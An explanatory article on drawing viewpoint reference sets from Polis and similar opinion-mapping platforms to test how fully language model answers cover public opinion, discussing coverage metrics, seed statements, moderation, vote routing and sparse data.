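# Polis, Remesh and similar opinion-mapping platforms as sources of viewpoint statements for testing AI responses

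## What opinion-mapping platforms produce and what a viewpoint reference set needs

Opinion-mapping platforms are websites where people write short statements about a public question and vote on each other's. Software then groups participants by how they voted and reports which opinions each group holds and which the groups share. Polis, an open-source program from 2012, is the best known, and Remesh is another. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) classes both as "collective response systems", which give up the richness of a small discussion so that many more people can take part.

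Governments and political movements use these platforms to consult the public. The statements and votes can also help test large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. If a user asks whether the state should tighten gun laws, a model can argue for one side or set out the range of opinion. To tell how much of that range an answer includes, a tester needs a list of the views people hold, called a reference set here. A finished Polis conversation seems like an obvious source for one.

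### A visit to a Polis conversation

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, uses a toy example about whether cats or dogs make the better pet. A participant follows a link from the convener, the person or body that sets up and moderates the conversation, and sees one statement, "Dogs are more social than cats!", with buttons for agree, disagree and pass and a count of the statements left. After each vote, a new statement appears. Some early statements may be about the participant rather than the question ("I currently own a cat"), which helps the convener interpret the results later.

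Participants can use a box under the card to add a statement of up to 140 characters. According to the instructions, a statement should contain a single idea, stand on its own and bring in something new. For example, someone who finds the debate too narrow can write that rabbits are undervalued. Depending on the settings, other participants see the new statement immediately or only after the convener approves it. Participants can leave after a handful of votes or cast hundreds.

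Polis participants cannot reply to one another. The platform's makers left out discussion threads so that individuals could not pull the conversation off topic (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Because each statement stands alone, the platform can also show it to any participant, in any order. The drawback, as Moats and Tseng point out in *Sorting a Public?*, is that participants have no direct way to clarify a position or change it in response to someone else.

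If the convener has switched on the full display, the participant also sees a map. It places people who voted alike close together and outlines the opinion groups. Clicking on a group brings up the statements that best separate its members from everyone else. Some conveners show a short list of statements instead, or nothing, because the map puts some audiences off and might influence how people vote.

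At the end, the convener has the statements, in the participants' own words, and a vote matrix with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Each cell is +1 for agree, −1 for disagree, 0 for a pass, or empty if the participant never saw the statement. The software calculates opinion groups from this matrix and reports between two and five of them. It also ranks the statements by group-informed consensus, a score that is high only when every group tends to agree. The top-ranked statements form the consensus list.

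The software does all this using only the votes, without processing the text, so Polis worked with Traditional Chinese "out of the box", as Small and colleagues put it. That is convenient for a convener, but anyone who wants a list of viewpoints has to combine duplicates separately, because the software keeps two statements that express the same view in different words as separate columns in the matrix.

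### From the wiki survey to Taiwan

The idea behind Polis comes from survey research. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) start from the old problem that answers to closed questions are easy to count but restrict what respondents can tell the researcher. They cite an experiment on what people value in a job. Nearly all respondents who were offered five answers picked one of them, but almost 60% of those who got the same question in open form gave an answer that was not among the five.

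A wiki survey gets around this by letting respondents write answers for later respondents to judge. Salganik and Levy wanted such surveys to be greedy (taking as much or as little as each person will give), collaborative (open to new answers) and adaptive (using the responses so far to decide what to ask next). They built a website, All Our Ideas, and in October 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office used it to open a survey about making the city greener. The office supplied 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents cast 31,893 votes and added 464 more ideas.

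For a viewpoint reference set, votes from Polis are more useful than votes from All Our Ideas. Polis participants vote on each statement separately, so the data can show how many of the people who voted on a statement accept it and how many reject it. All Our Ideas respondents choose the better of two ideas, which works well for ranking but reveals only a relative preference, since a respondent may dislike both.

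Small and colleagues date the first work on Polis to 2012. According to *Polis* (2023), an entry in Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the platform's makers had in mind the protests in Iran in 2009 and 2010 and Occupy Wall Street in 2011. Polis became widely known through its use in Taiwan. After the 2014 Sunflower Movement, a mass protest, the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a meeting of g0v, a network of volunteer programmers, and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. This led to vTaiwan, a consultation process that used Polis as one of its tools. vTaiwan's most famous case concerned the ride-hailing company Uber.

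Records from the time date that case to the summer of 2015, although Gelauff puts it in 2018 and Participedia in 2016. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a case study by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, gives August 2015. Moats and Tseng reproduce the platform's timestamps, which show that the moderator entered the first seed statements (those a convener adds before participants arrive) on 30 June 2015. Official voting began on 15 July and the exercise lasted about a month. A transcript at archive.tw (2015) records the meeting of 27 August 2015 at which ministries, Uber and taxi firms responded to the results. The 2016 date probably comes from the government's agreement to ratify the points of consensus, which Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* dates to 23 May 2016, and the 2018 date from the year of the report that Gelauff cites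 for the case.

Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes in one conversation, so the average participant voted on about 14% of the statements. Small and colleagues removed the statements that moderators had rejected and the people who had voted fewer than seven times, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements.

Polis became open source in 2016, after requests from Taiwan's government, and many other platforms derive from it. Gelauff lists versions of the same software in the Netherlands, Slovakia and Italy, among other places, and platforms such as Brazil's EJ that rebuilt the method in new code. As of August 2026, two derived platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit, no longer use Polis's engine for the calculations. Anyone who receives "Polis data" should therefore ask which program produced the groups.

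### What a reference set is for

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what such a test should measure. It borrows the term "Overton window" from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question put to a model, the paper defines the window as the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Further restrictions may apply, for instance on safety grounds. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the answers in the window, or a synthesis of them. This aim differs from making a model answer as one particular group would, and from matching how often each answer occurs in a population.

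Under the definition, a view can fall within the window because many people support it or because there is evidence for it. Votes in a Polis conversation can establish only that many participants support a view. A reference set that comes from votes alone may therefore lack a position that specialists take seriously but hardly any participant holds.

The procedure that Sorensen and colleagues suggest is close to what Polis already does. They would survey people for answers to a question, cluster the answers, and poll again to drop those below a minimum level of support. The tester would then extract the answers from a model's response and compare them with the list. Sorensen and colleagues also worry about false balance, in which a response presents a fringe position as the equal of a widely held one. They suggest that the response could state how much support each view has. A reference set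 should therefore record that support too, so that testers can check these statements.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a number. They treat a viewpoint as covered if a majority of the people who hold it feel that the response represents their view. For one question and one response:

coverage = covered viewpoints ÷ all viewpoints in the reference set

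Every viewpoint counts the same here, however few people hold it. That follows the definition, but it becomes awkward when a question has a long tail of rare opinions, so they add a second version that gives each viewpoint a weight equal to its share of the population:

weighted coverage = sum of the population shares of the covered viewpoints

Their example question is whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. They found six distinct viewpoints on it. Suppose a response gives two of them. One, held by about 61% of participants, is that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence. The other, held by about 5%, is the mixed position that regulation is acceptable but people have a right to bear arms. Coverage is 2/6, or about 0.33. Weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66.

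Neither figure drops if the response also contains views that nobody holds. A model could raise its coverage simply by listing every position it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, therefore pair coverage with a second measure:

validity = supported viewpoints in the response ÷ all viewpoints in the response

Here a viewpoint counts as supported if it appears in the reference set. The first row of the table below is the published gun-control example with validity added, and the other two rows are variations of that example.

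| Viewpoints in the response | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter laws (61%) and the mixed position (5%) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Only the other four viewpoints (about 34% together) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Stricter laws, the mixed position and one view that no participant holds | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The second row shows how much the choice of weights affects the result. A response that leaves out the majority's opinion gets twice the plain coverage of the published example but about half the weighted coverage. Neither measure is wrong, but a tester who reports only one should explain why.

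All these figures also depend on how the list divides opinion into viewpoints. If the gun-control list had included the majority view twice, in different words, the same response would have covered three of seven entries and scored 0.43. Wu and Bodhwani ask for deduplication for a related reason, so that a model gets no credit for paraphrasing itself. The 98 statements left in the Uber conversation express fewer than 98 viewpoints, and using them unedited would reward a model for repeating whatever participants wrote most often.

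Counting each opinion group as one viewpoint produces too few viewpoints. The Uber participants fell into two groups, roughly for and against the company, so a reference set with one entry per group would have two entries. A response that mentioned support and opposition in a single sentence could then score 1.0. Moats and Tseng reread the statements and found more varied positions than the two groups suggest. For example, many statements on the "anti-Uber" side were more about long-standing problems in the taxi trade than about Uber's breaches of the rules.

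### Common ground and disagreement

A more basic mismatch is in what the platforms are for. Small and colleagues hypothesised that showing people their common ground in real time would help move deadlocked policy issues. On the vTaiwan page for the Uber consultation, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers pointed participants to a list of "common opinions", on which people with different positions agreed. They added that the system was meant to find diverse groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads. That is a sensible aim for a consultation, but weighted coverage requires counting how many people hold each opinion, and a reference set has to include the opinions that the groups did not share.

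One statement from the Uber conversation shows how a view can get lost. It called on the government to suspend Uber's business and added that citizens did not need to express opinions on the matter. According to Moats and Tseng, it was still popular on the second day of voting in the group that favoured tighter regulation, but by the end it had received more disagree votes than any other statement. At the August meeting, the host gave one sentence to what seems to be the same position, noted that more and more people had come to oppose it, and turned to six joint recommendations. A ministry looking for a workable rule loses little by this. But under the definition of a reasonable answer, whether the statement qualifies depends on how many people agreed with it, regardless of how many disagreed.

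The consensus list fits the definition less well than one might expect. Sorensen and colleagues also define a "correct" answer as one that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A statement that nearly everyone in every opinion group supports is closer to a correct answer in this sense than to one reasonable answer among several. In Taiwan, for instance, both sides agreed that Uber drivers should have liability insurance. A good response might well mention this, but that would not show that the model can represent either side.

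The wording of a complaint also affects whether it divides participants. Small and colleagues report that members of the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but accepted that taxi services could improve. A list that keeps only the widely shared wording would leave out the sharper opinion, which some participants held.

Polis still records disagreement. The vote matrix keeps every vote, the map shows the groups, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* describes a process in which both consensus and divisive statements usually go to the people who will discuss them next. The disagreement is lost when someone treats the consensus list as the whole result. Wu and Bodhwani warn in general terms that broad agreement may be a valuable goal but should not be assumed to preserve the full distribution of disagreement. In the Uber case, a reference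 set made only from the consensus list would include insurance, safety and fair regulation, but omit whether Uber was already regulated enough, which divided the two groups.

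## Setting up the conversation: the question, the participants, the seed statements and moderation

A view appears in the vote matrix only if somebody writes it as a statement and the convener lets other people see it. Both depend on how the convener words the question, whom they invite, which statements they supply and which they remove. Choices that make a consultation run smoothly can also narrow the range of views, so a tester needs to know what those choices were.

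### The question

Small and colleagues advise conveners against narrow prompts. "Should we change the time for this meeting?" leaves participants little to write beyond yes and no, and "Should we ban all guns?" leads them towards an answer. They suggest that a good prompt can be as general as "What problems are you facing?", as long as the participants share a context, such as working for the same employer. They also advise against ranking questions, such as what colour to paint a bike shed, because agree votes don't show which option people prefer.

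Broad prompts also have a drawback, because they spread the statements across many topics. In a 2018 conversation, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, were asked what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, used Anthropic's language model Claude to sort the statements into topics and got 23, from historic preservation to animal control. This range is useful to a town that wants to know what bothers its residents, but a tester interested in one issue, such as drug policy, gets only the statements that happen to concern it, and they may not include every side of the argument.

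Model tests usually ask about one issue, often in a form that would make a poor conversation prompt, like the two-sided gun-control question from the previous section. But the conversation prompt can differ from the test question. For example, "What, if anything, should the government do about guns?" keeps participants on one issue and leaves room for answers that the two-sided version doesn't suggest. The tester can later pick out the statements that answer the test question.

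The words "if anything" make room for people who would rather the government did nothing. Prompts often exclude them by accident. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a vTaiwan event in December 2024 that asked which aspects Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. Someone who opposes regulation can still say so, but they have to reject the question's premise, and a moderator may then treat the statement as off topic.

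### The participants

A convener can open the conversation to anyone with the link or recruit a panel, usually by lot, to resemble the population. The Uber conversation in Taiwan was open, but according to Small and colleagues, the facilitators also invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and paid for Facebook posts to reach people of different genders in different parts of the country. They stopped recruiting once they thought they had enough people to gauge public sentiment. Inviting the people most affected makes sense for a reference set because a taxi driver may raise points that would not occur to a passenger. However, the invitations do not show who took part, and only about 100 of the participants wrote anything.

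Austria's Klimarat, a 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy, gives a clearer picture because it used both a recruited panel and open participation. Between its fourth and fifth weekends, the assembly put draft ideas to the whole country in five open Polis conversations, on energy, housing, mobility, food and land use, and production and consumption. Paice and Rausch, who helped run the conversations, describe the results in a case study, *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*.

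The country's largest tabloid put the conversations on its front page, and conservative newspapers and networks of small-town mayors also spread the word. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part. Despite this publicity, about 3,500 of the 6,267 users in the web statistics were in Vienna, which has only about a fifth of Austria's population. In all five conversations, the group in favour of climate measures was much larger than the sceptical group. On housing, it had 904 members to the sceptics' 357. Paice and Rausch think people who wanted climate action were probably keener to join, but the organisers had collected no demographic data, so they could not check or correct the balance.

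Members of the assembly noticed this, and some doubted that the results deserved much attention. According to the case study, the members interviewed for the *Evaluation Report of the Austrian Climate Citizens' Assembly* (Buzogány et al., 2022) liked the idea of involving the public but had only criticism for the Polis exercise.

The imbalance would matter less to a tester. The sceptics were outnumbered, but enough of them took part to form an opinion group in every conversation, so their objections are in the data. Most of the sceptical group in the housing conversation, for example, agreed that old houses often cannot switch to renewable energy. The imbalance does not harm plain coverage, but it would invalidate weighted coverage, which depends on population shares. An open conversation also cannot show who never heard of it or chose to stay away.

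Recruiting a panel reduces self-selection but doesn't end it. Statistik Austria, the national statistics office, drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the population register for the Klimarat. Only about one in nine of those invited agreed to take part, the radio station FM4 reported. Yang and Bachmann give a similar figure for a Swiss panel on arts funding, where 37 of 300 people accepted. The Klimarat planned for 100 members and got 84, partly because Covid vaccination rules kept some people out. Such rules may well exclude people with distinctive views about what the state should be allowed to require. Organisers can balance a panel by age or region, but they rarely know the opinions of the people who declined.

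A tester with enough money could use both a panel and open invitations. The panel gives usable population shares, and open invitations to particular groups can add positions the panel lacks. The convener would have to keep the two sets of votes separate and calculate the shares from the panel alone. Panels can work on Polis, as when Anthropic used one of about 1,000 US adults for Collective Constitutional AI, which a later section covers.

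### Evidence from 119 conversations

Gelauff's dataset of Polis conversations provides evidence on how conveners usually handle seed statements and moderation. No public index of Polis conversations exists, because anyone can run the software on their own server. Gelauff therefore searched the web and digital archives for mentions of conversations and downloaded the data wherever the convener had published it. This produced 329 export folders, which Gelauff reduced to 271 separate conversations, mostly by removing duplicates. Gelauff then dropped 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period and eight with suspect votes or other problems. The remaining 119 contain about 6.9 million votes.

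These conversations all left a public trace, so they are not a random sample. The collection omits small conversations and those whose conveners kept their data private. One Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of the 119. Another conversation, run by the German political movement Aufstehen, accounts for nearly 30% of all participants, so totals across the collection can reflect a few very large events. Gelauff advises readers to pay more attention to the range of practice than to the exact percentages.

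The exports also do not record when a moderator approved or rejected a statement, so Gelauff had to estimate this from the times of the votes. Since nobody assigned conveners to different settings, the data cannot show that a setting caused a result.

### Seed statements

Around 90% of participants only vote and never write a statement, according to the 2023 paper by Small and colleagues. The first participants to arrive can vote only on statements the convener has written. *Listening at Scale with Polis* (2021), an article by Hypha, a technology cooperative that has contributed to Polis, lists a lack of representative seed statements as one way to misuse the platform.

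In Gelauff's collection, the median convener wrote 23 seed statements before opening the conversation, and half of conveners wrote between 16 and 32. Seeds made up 17.6% of the final statements in the median conversation and 77% in the highest case. A reference set drawn from a conversation with such a high share of seeds would mostly contain the convener's idea of what people think, along with participants' votes on those statements.

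Participants agreed with the seeds less often than with each other's statements. A majority of voters agreed with 70.1% of seeds, compared with 84.2% of approved participant statements. Disagree votes made up 29.4% of the votes on seeds and 17.0% of those on participant statements. Gelauff does not settle on a cause. The routing rule may contribute, because it favours statements that people agree with. Another likely reason is that conveners write statements for several sides, including ones they do not belong to, while participants mostly write what they and people like them believe.

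Whatever the cause, seeds were almost twice as likely as participant statements to fall short of majority agreement. This is useful for a reference set, which needs positions that most people reject as well as those they share. A convener who drops unpopular seeds to make the conversation more pleasant would remove some of the statements a tester most needs.

The Klimarat's seed statements came mainly from one side. The assembly's working groups wrote about 20 for each topic. According to a government answer published by the Austrian Parliament, the assembly wanted to check how well the public would accept its recommendations and to gather consensus-oriented ones from the population. Some seeds were deliberately controversial, but they were still proposals from a body looking for ways to protect the climate.

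The public then added 5,761 statements, so the seeds were less than 2% of the total. But several of the statements that best separated the two housing groups were seeds, such as a proposal to make owners replace old heating systems. The assembly's agenda therefore helped determine what the groups appeared to disagree about. Seeds written by a sceptic might have drawn out other disagreements, such as over who should pay.

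How seed statements are presented can also affect the results. The organisers put "Climate Council:" in front of each seed so that people could find the assembly's ideas among the thousands of others. Paice and Rausch acknowledge that some people may have voted on the label instead of the statement. Before a national radio broadcast, the organisers moved the seeds to the front of the queue using a function meant for demographic questions, which temporarily skewed the grouping.

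Conveners can also add seeds during the conversation, and 61% of those in Gelauff's collection did, with a median of nine. This is the easiest way to add a known position that has not come up. Later seeds can also be reworded participant statements, because Polis has no way to edit a statement and a convener who wants to fix the wording has to reject the original and enter a new version as a seed. Gelauff found that 9.8% of later seeds were near-copies of an earlier participant statement, while only 0.2% closely resembled one written afterwards, so a tester can't assume that every seed was the convener's idea.

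### Moderation

New statements need approval before they appear under strict moderation, while permissive moderation shows them immediately and lets a moderator remove them later. Strict moderation can keep participants from seeing abusive statements, but if a statement waits two days for approval, people who vote during those two days won't see it. Of the 115 conversations for which Gelauff could establish the setting, 59 used strict moderation.

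Moderators rejected about 45% of all the statements that participants submitted, but the table shows that this overall rate is a poor guide to a typical conversation. The table separates conversations in which participants got through most of the available statements (which Gelauff calls "exhaustible") from open-ended ones, in which they got through only a small part.

| | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
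|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements submitted by participants | 5,418 | 31,948 |
| Rejected, all statements counted together | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Rejected in the median conversation | 14.0% | 30.1% |

A few large conversations in which moderators rejected many statements raise the combined figures. Moderators left another 17% of statements undecided, and under strict moderation participants never see those either.

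In its official guidance, *Moderation*, the Computational Democracy Project tells conveners to reject spam, irrelevant remarks, duplicates and statements with more than one idea. Rejecting spam such as "dfs34f43sdf" loses nothing, but the other categories call for judgement, and rejecting a statement under any of them can remove a viewpoint from the reference set.

The guidance treats "We need better traffic management" and "Traffic management has been really bad" as duplicates and recommends keeping only the first. But someone could agree with the second and reject the first because they think the city should give up on traffic management and build roads. The guidance does tell moderators to keep statements with subtly different meanings, but it leaves them to decide what counts as different. In the Uber conversation, moderators removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant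 or already covered. Small and colleagues explain that they advised heavier pruning then than they did later because Polis had no routing at the time.

Statements with two ideas are a problem because a vote doesn't show which idea the person was responding to. The guidance is to split them and enter the parts as seeds. This makes the votes easier to interpret, but some viewpoints consist of the combination, like the mixed position in the gun-control example, and after a split no single statement expresses them. A tester would have to look for people who agreed with both halves, and many participants will have voted on only one.

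Removing statements as off-topic can exclude legitimate views. In the 2023 paper, Small and colleagues report that they have seen moderators remove "perfectly reasonable positions" because those positions challenged the assumptions behind the prompt. The people who hold them are already at a disadvantage when the prompt is presumptuous. There are good reasons not to show participants offensive statements, but some contain a policy position along with the insult. A convener can enter that position as a seed in civil language. If the tester later wants to exclude it on safety grounds, that should be a separate and visible decision.

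Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes from other participants with statements from the same conversations that had as many votes. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, mostly because passes were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was 2.6 points higher, which could be chance. We would expect this pattern if moderators mostly removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant, rather than ones they simply disliked. But the comparison covers only statements that were visible long enough to collect votes, a small part of the roughly 17,000 rejections, so it cannot show how moderators treated statements that nobody else saw.

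Small and colleagues concluded in 2023 that moderators should remove only abuse and leave repetition to the routing software. They argue that small changes in wording affect how people vote, and that moderators may be quicker to reject the phrasing of people unlike themselves. Paice and Rausch drew the opposite lesson from the Klimarat. They started with light moderation and tightened it when duplicates accumulated. Participants complained about seeing the same idea repeatedly, and about a counter that still showed "100+" after hours of voting. For a future national conversation, they recommend a larger moderation team and a cap on the number of statements.

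Each has a point, but a tester has more reason than a government to tolerate repetition. A tester can easily merge two statements after the vote, but can't recover votes on a statement that participants never saw. If moderators have to reject statements, the loss is partly reversible because the data export includes the text of rejected statements, marked as such. Anyone who builds a reference set should read them.

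### Seeds written by language models

Writing good seed statements takes training and knowledge of the debate, and many conveners lack one or the other. In their 2023 paper, Small and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft the statements from social media posts and archives of public debates, which they think would reduce the convener's influence. A model can also produce a hundred candidates in a minute, including positions that the convener finds distasteful or has never encountered.

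They did not test model-written seeds in a live conversation. The closest they came was asking Claude to write new consensus statements from a summary of the Bowling Green results. Claude wrote statements such as "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." Few people would vote against that statement, and it adds nothing to a list of viewpoints.

In a second experiment, Small and colleagues had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements and found that its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive of the two opinion groups. The experiment covered one town and used a 2023 model, so the result may not hold for current models, but a convener can easily repeat the check. A model that leans towards one group may also write that group's positions more persuasively or with more variety.

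If a model writes the seed statements, it may leave out a position that models tend to overlook. Unless a participant adds that position, the reference set will lack it too, and the model under test can omit it and still score full coverage. Participants can vote against a bad seed, but voting does not add missing positions. Using a different model from the one under test to write the seeds helps only if the two overlook different positions.

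It is therefore safer to add model-written seeds to a list that people have already written than to start with them. Participants should also know about them. Small and colleagues worry that labelling each statement would change how people vote, as the "Climate Council:" prefix may have done. They propose either telling participants at the start that a model wrote some of the statements and identifying which ones only at the end, or revealing each statement's source right after people vote on it.

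### Settings to record

Much of this information disappears unless the convener writes it down. Only 22 of Gelauff's 119 conversations had a recorded end date, and nine had a record of whether seeds took priority. Anyone who wants others to be able to judge their reference set should keep:

- the exact prompt and introductory text, in the original language
- how people heard about the conversation, who was eligible, and for a panel, how many declined
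- any demographic questions, with the answers
- every seed, with its author, the time it went in, and any label or priority it had
- for model-written seeds, the model, the instructions and source material it received, and any human edits
- the moderation setting, with the date of any change
- the written rules for rejecting statements, and the time and reason for each rejection
- the dates on which voting opened, new statements stopped and voting closed

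## Collecting votes: which statements participants are shown

The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants and 128 statements. That allows about 42,500 possible votes, and the median number of votes cast, 10,449, would be a quarter of them. The share was lower in the Uber conversation, at 14% based on Moats and Tseng's totals and only about 5%, or 10.57 votes per participant on 197 statements, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022).

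Once participants can add statements, some votes will inevitably be missing, because few people will vote on hundreds of statements. A platform can show everyone the same ranked list, as the debating platform LiquidFeedback does, or pick different statements for different people, as Polis does. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes both as open problems, since researchers have not yet defined what a good choice should achieve.

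Votes are also spread unevenly across participants and statements. A quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, while a tenth cast 136 or more. People who arrive early miss later statements unless they come back, and only about 8.5% demonstrably did. Early statements therefore collect more votes, as Small and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 43,542 statements, 21,432 got at least ten votes from people other than their author. Moderators had rejected many of the others, but a statement that passes moderation can still get only a handful of votes.

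Suppose 10% of participants hold a view, and a statement expressing it gets votes from 12 people picked at random. There is a 28% chance that none of the 12 holds the view, in which case the statement looks as if everybody rejects it.

### How Polis picks the next statement

Gelauff sets out the routing formula from the source code. It is the same one that Small and colleagues published in 2021:

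importance = (1 − p)(E + 1)a

priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

The symbols mean:

- S: the number of responses to the statement so far, counting agrees, disagrees and passes
- a: the smoothed share of agree votes, (A + 1)/(S + 2), where A is the number of agrees
- p: the smoothed share of passes, (P + 1)/(S + 2), where P is the number of passes
- E: the statement's extremity, which is its distance from the centre of the two-dimensional opinion map

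Smoothing sets a and p to one half for a statement without votes. The factor containing S raises the priority of new statements. It starts at 9, drops to 3 after ten votes and approaches 1 as more votes come in. The software then draws the next statement at random, with each statement's chance proportional to its priority.

The table gives the priority of a statement with an extremity of zero.

| Votes so far | All agree | Half agree, half disagree | All disagree | All pass |
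|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 6.35 | 1.89 | 0.053 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.0012 | 0.000001 |

After ten votes, *a* is 11/12 if everyone agreed and 1/12 if everyone disagreed. The ratio of 11 is then squared, so the statement everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown. After thirty votes, the values are 31/32 and 1/32, and it is 961 times as likely to be shown. Unpopular statements therefore stop collecting votes early. This is a reasonable use of participants' time when the goal is to find common ground, but a poor way to measure how many people hold a minority view.

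Extremity, by contrast, favors statements that split the groups. It is close to zero when everybody votes alike on a statement and higher when the groups vote differently. After thirty votes, an evenly split statement needs an extremity of 0.94 to be as likely to appear as a unanimously supported one with an extremity of zero, but a statement with 8 agrees and 22 disagrees needs about 2.4. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, a page of the Polis documentation, describes divisive statements as more likely to appear. That is true only when the split is strong enough to make up for the missing agreement. The software also calculates extremity from the votes, so some of the people who hold a minority view have to see the statement before its extremity can rise.

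Passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagreement does. With extremity held at zero, a new statement's priority falls to about one eightieth of its starting value if the first three people pass, and to a fifth if they disagree. The formula treats passes as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinion because of its technical language. Participants could therefore stop seeing a position that specialists take seriously, so a convener who seeds one should write it in everyday words.

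Statements about the participant, such as "I currently own a cat", have a fixed priority of 49, almost ten times that of a new statement with no extremity, which is why the Klimarat's seed statements were shown first.

Small and colleagues call the routing "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic". They point out, for example, that the bonus for new statements fades at the same rate whether a conversation has 50 statements or 5,000, although it probably should not.

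### Different rules in different years

According to Gelauff, every statement had the same priority until January 2018, when the formula came into use. A bug made the priorities uniform again from March 2025 until July 2026, when the formula returned. A statement with few votes and little support in a 2020 conversation may therefore have been shown to fewer participants because the formula gave it low priority. This could not have happened in 2016 or late 2025.

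Conversations from these periods are therefore not directly comparable. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Some of this agreement may come from a formula that keeps showing people statements others liked. Gelauff suggests testing this by using the bug as a natural experiment, which first requires identifying the conversations it affected. Their dates may not be enough to identify them, because conveners who run their own servers can be using an older version of the software. Agora, one of the derived platforms, lets participants choose the order of statements.

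In July 2025 one of Polis's makers, posting as colinmegill, suggested changing the rule again so that 30% of statements would come from topics personalised to the participant. People would probably vote more, but a larger share of the votes on each statement would come from people who cared about its topic, making the votes a worse guide to everyone else's opinion.

### Exhaustible and open-ended conversations

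The number of statements affects sparsity more than the number of participants does. The Computational Democracy Project's *Scale* calls the number of statements the tightest constraint on the method. In Gelauff's data, conversations with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant, so the average participant voted on a smaller share of the statements.

| Median | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
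|---|---|---|
| Share of available statements the participant voted on | 93% | 15% |
| Votes in the first session | 33 | 27 |
| Statements in the conversation | 85 | 208 |

Participants who had fewer statements to vote on cast more votes in the same time, a little under four minutes. Gelauff thinks people may keep voting when they can see they are nearly done, but nobody has tested this in a controlled trial.

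The 93% estimates the share of statements open for voting during a participant's visit that the participant voted on. It does not mean that the matrix is 93% full, because the 85 statements include some that were added after the visit and some that moderators held back. Dividing the median number of votes by the median number of statements gives about 39% for exhaustible conversations and 13% for open-ended ones.

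For a reference set, an exhaustible conversation gives better measurements, but an open-ended one collects more statements. Some conversations are exhaustible only because the convener approved few or no statements from participants, and a dense vote matrix doesn't help if many viewpoints are missing from it. The safest design is probably to run both in turn. The convener first collects statements in an open conversation, then closes submissions, removes repeated statements and puts 30 to 40 to a vote that most people can finish. Because so few participants return, the second round needs its own invitations, or preferably a recruited panel.

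### The author's automatic vote

Polis records an agree vote for whoever submits a statement and never asks them to vote on it. That vote may not reflect their opinion, because people may also write a statement to see how others react or to put the other side's case.

Gelauff estimated how often the automatic vote is wrong by predicting how each author would vote on their own statement. The prediction is based on the author's votes on earlier statements and on how other participants' votes on those statements correlate with their votes on the new one. If people who vote like the author mostly reject the new statement, the method predicts that the author would too. It produced a usable score for 6,980 of 14,105 participant statements and predicted that the author would disagree with 1,289 of those (18.5%).

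This is a prediction that no one checked with the authors. The method would misread an author with an unusual combination of views, the kind a tester wants to hear from. The true error rate could well be lower than 18.5%.

A wrong vote matters most on a statement with few votes, where it can be the only agree. A statement with the automatic agree and two disagrees appears to have the support of a third of its voters, although neither person who actually voted on it agreed. Seeds cause the same problem on a larger scale. The software records their automatic agree votes under the convener's ID, so a convener who writes 23 seeds for opposing sides appears as a participant who agrees with all of them. The export lists each statement's author, so a tester can identify and delete these votes before counting.

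### What incomplete votes can show about representation

Even accurate agreement rates don't show whether the same people support two statements, which a tester needs to know. Halpern and colleagues give an example with three statements, each supported by half the participants. One half supports only the first statement, and the other half supports both the second and the third. A tester who can keep only two statements has to keep the first, or half the participants will support nothing on the list. Because the three totals are identical, the tester can learn this only from people who voted on at least two of the three statements.

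Such people are scarce in an open-ended conversation. The medians for these conversations in Gelauff's data are 208 statements, 472 participants and 27 votes per participant. If the platform showed statements at random, only about eight people would have voted on both statements in any given pair. The medians for exhaustible conversations are 85 statements, 203 participants and 33 votes per participant, which would give about 30 people per pair from less than half as many participants.

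Halpern and colleagues ask how many votes it takes to choose a representative list of statements. Their basic standard is justified representation. If n participants vote and the list has k places, any n/k people who all agree with some statement are a large enough group to deserve a place, so at least one of them must agree with something on the list. With 1,000 participants and ten places, the standard protects groups of at least 100, but not a group of 60. A tester who wants to protect views held by 5% of participants therefore needs a list of at least 20 statements.

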